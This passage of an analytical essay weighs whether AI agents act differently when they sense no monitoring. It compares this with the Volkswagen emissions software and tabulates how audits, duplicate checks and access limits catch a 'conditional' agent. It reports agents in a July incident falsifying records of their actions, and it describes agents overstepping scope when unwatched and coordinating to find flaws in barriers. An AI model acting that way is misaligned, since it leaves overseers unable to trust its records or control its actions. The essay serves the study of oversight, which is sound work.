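A system can behave differently during tests without having a mind. In 2015 American regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a language model could acquire a similar pattern in training without anyone intending it. In both cases, accurate test results would lead to a wrong forecast of how the system behaves in use.

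The doubters can answer that adapting to a test is itself a behaviour, so testers can measure it. Regulators who learned from the Volkswagen case measure emissions on ordinary roads. Testers can likewise vary the signs that an agent is being monitored and see whether its failure rate changes. This answer holds as long as testers know which signs matter and the system can't distinguish a disguised test from real use. A more capable model may detect differences that the testers overlooked.

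The doubters can also object that if a bad test result shows that an agent is dangerous and a good one shows that it is hiding something, no evidence could count in its favour. Those who are worried can answer this objection only by saying what evidence would change their minds. The agents' written reasoning is one candidate, since the agents in the July incident tried to falsify records of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. OpenAI plans to monitor such reasoning more closely. Monitors will have some warning if models keep writing their plans down openly, but training that rewarded innocent-looking reasoning could remove that warning.

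### Two agents with the same test score

Suppose testers give two agents 10,000 tasks each, and each agent oversteps its authorised scope in 100 of them, a measured rate of 1%. The first does so at random, in about 1% of tasks of every kind. The second does so whenever it finds no sign of monitoring, and only then. This happens in 100 tasks, where the testers' monitoring has gaps.

A firm then uses each agent for 10,000 tasks a month, with no visible monitoring in 2,000 of them. The random agent will overstep about 100 times, and the conditional agent 2,000 times. If the testers had visibly monitored every test, the conditional agent would have had a perfect score and the firm would probably have preferred it.

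The table shows how several limits would work, assuming that the random agent's errors are independent.

| Limit | Random agent | Conditional agent |
|---|---|---|
| Allow use if the measured rate is no more than 1% | 100 violations a month, as expected | 2,000 violations a month |
| Act only if a second copy independently chooses the same action | About 1 violation a month | Still 2,000, because both copies respond to the same gap |
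| Review a tenth of tasks, with the agent able to see which | Finds about 10 violations, which reveals the true rate | Finds none |
| Review a tenth of tasks chosen secretly afterwards, from records the agent can't alter | Finds about 10 | Finds about 200, which reveals the true rate |
| Have the bank reject payments above a cap | Limits each loss | Limits each loss, unless the agent finds a way around the bank |
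| Give the agent no access to payments | No payments | No payments, unless it gains access some other way |

For the random agent, a good test and a second check may be enough. The conditional agent requires secret reviews or limits that hold whatever it does. Banks already use such methods on their staff. Auditors arrive unannounced, and some banks make employees take two consecutive weeks' leave so that whoever covers their accounts can notice a fraud. These methods come from experience with people who behave differently when someone is watching, so they may be a better model for this problem than weapons rules.

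The testers could have told the two agents apart by sorting the violations by whether the task was monitored. All 100 of the conditional agent's violations happened in tasks without monitoring, whereas only about one of the random agent's would have. But the testers would have had to suspect that monitoring mattered and know where it had failed.

Limits outside the agent can also fail if the agent searches for ways past them. Suppose a barrier has one flaw among a million possible routes. An agent that accidentally tries a random route 100 times a month has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the flaw that month. But 1,200 agents that divide the routes among themselves and try up to 1,000 each will find it. The barrier is the same in both cases, so its designers have to predict how the agents will behave to know how strong to make it.

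A regulator who isn't sure which kind of agent a company has built must still choose a limit. Even a 5% chance that the agent is the conditional kind raises the expected number of violations from 100 a month to 195. If each violation costs a few pounds, the regulator might accept that and rely on reviews to find out which kind it is. If a single violation could shut down a hospital, the regulator should insist on limits that work for both kinds, even though the agent will be less useful.

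None of these calculations depends on what either agent wants, so doubters and worriers can use the same table. They will still disagree about how likely the second column is. Their views about machine goals may explain part of that disagreement, but they have to estimate how often an agent will overstep in conditions that nobody has tested. Whoever writes the rule has to make this estimate too, because even relying on the test score means assuming that the agent will behave the same way when it sees no sign of monitoring.
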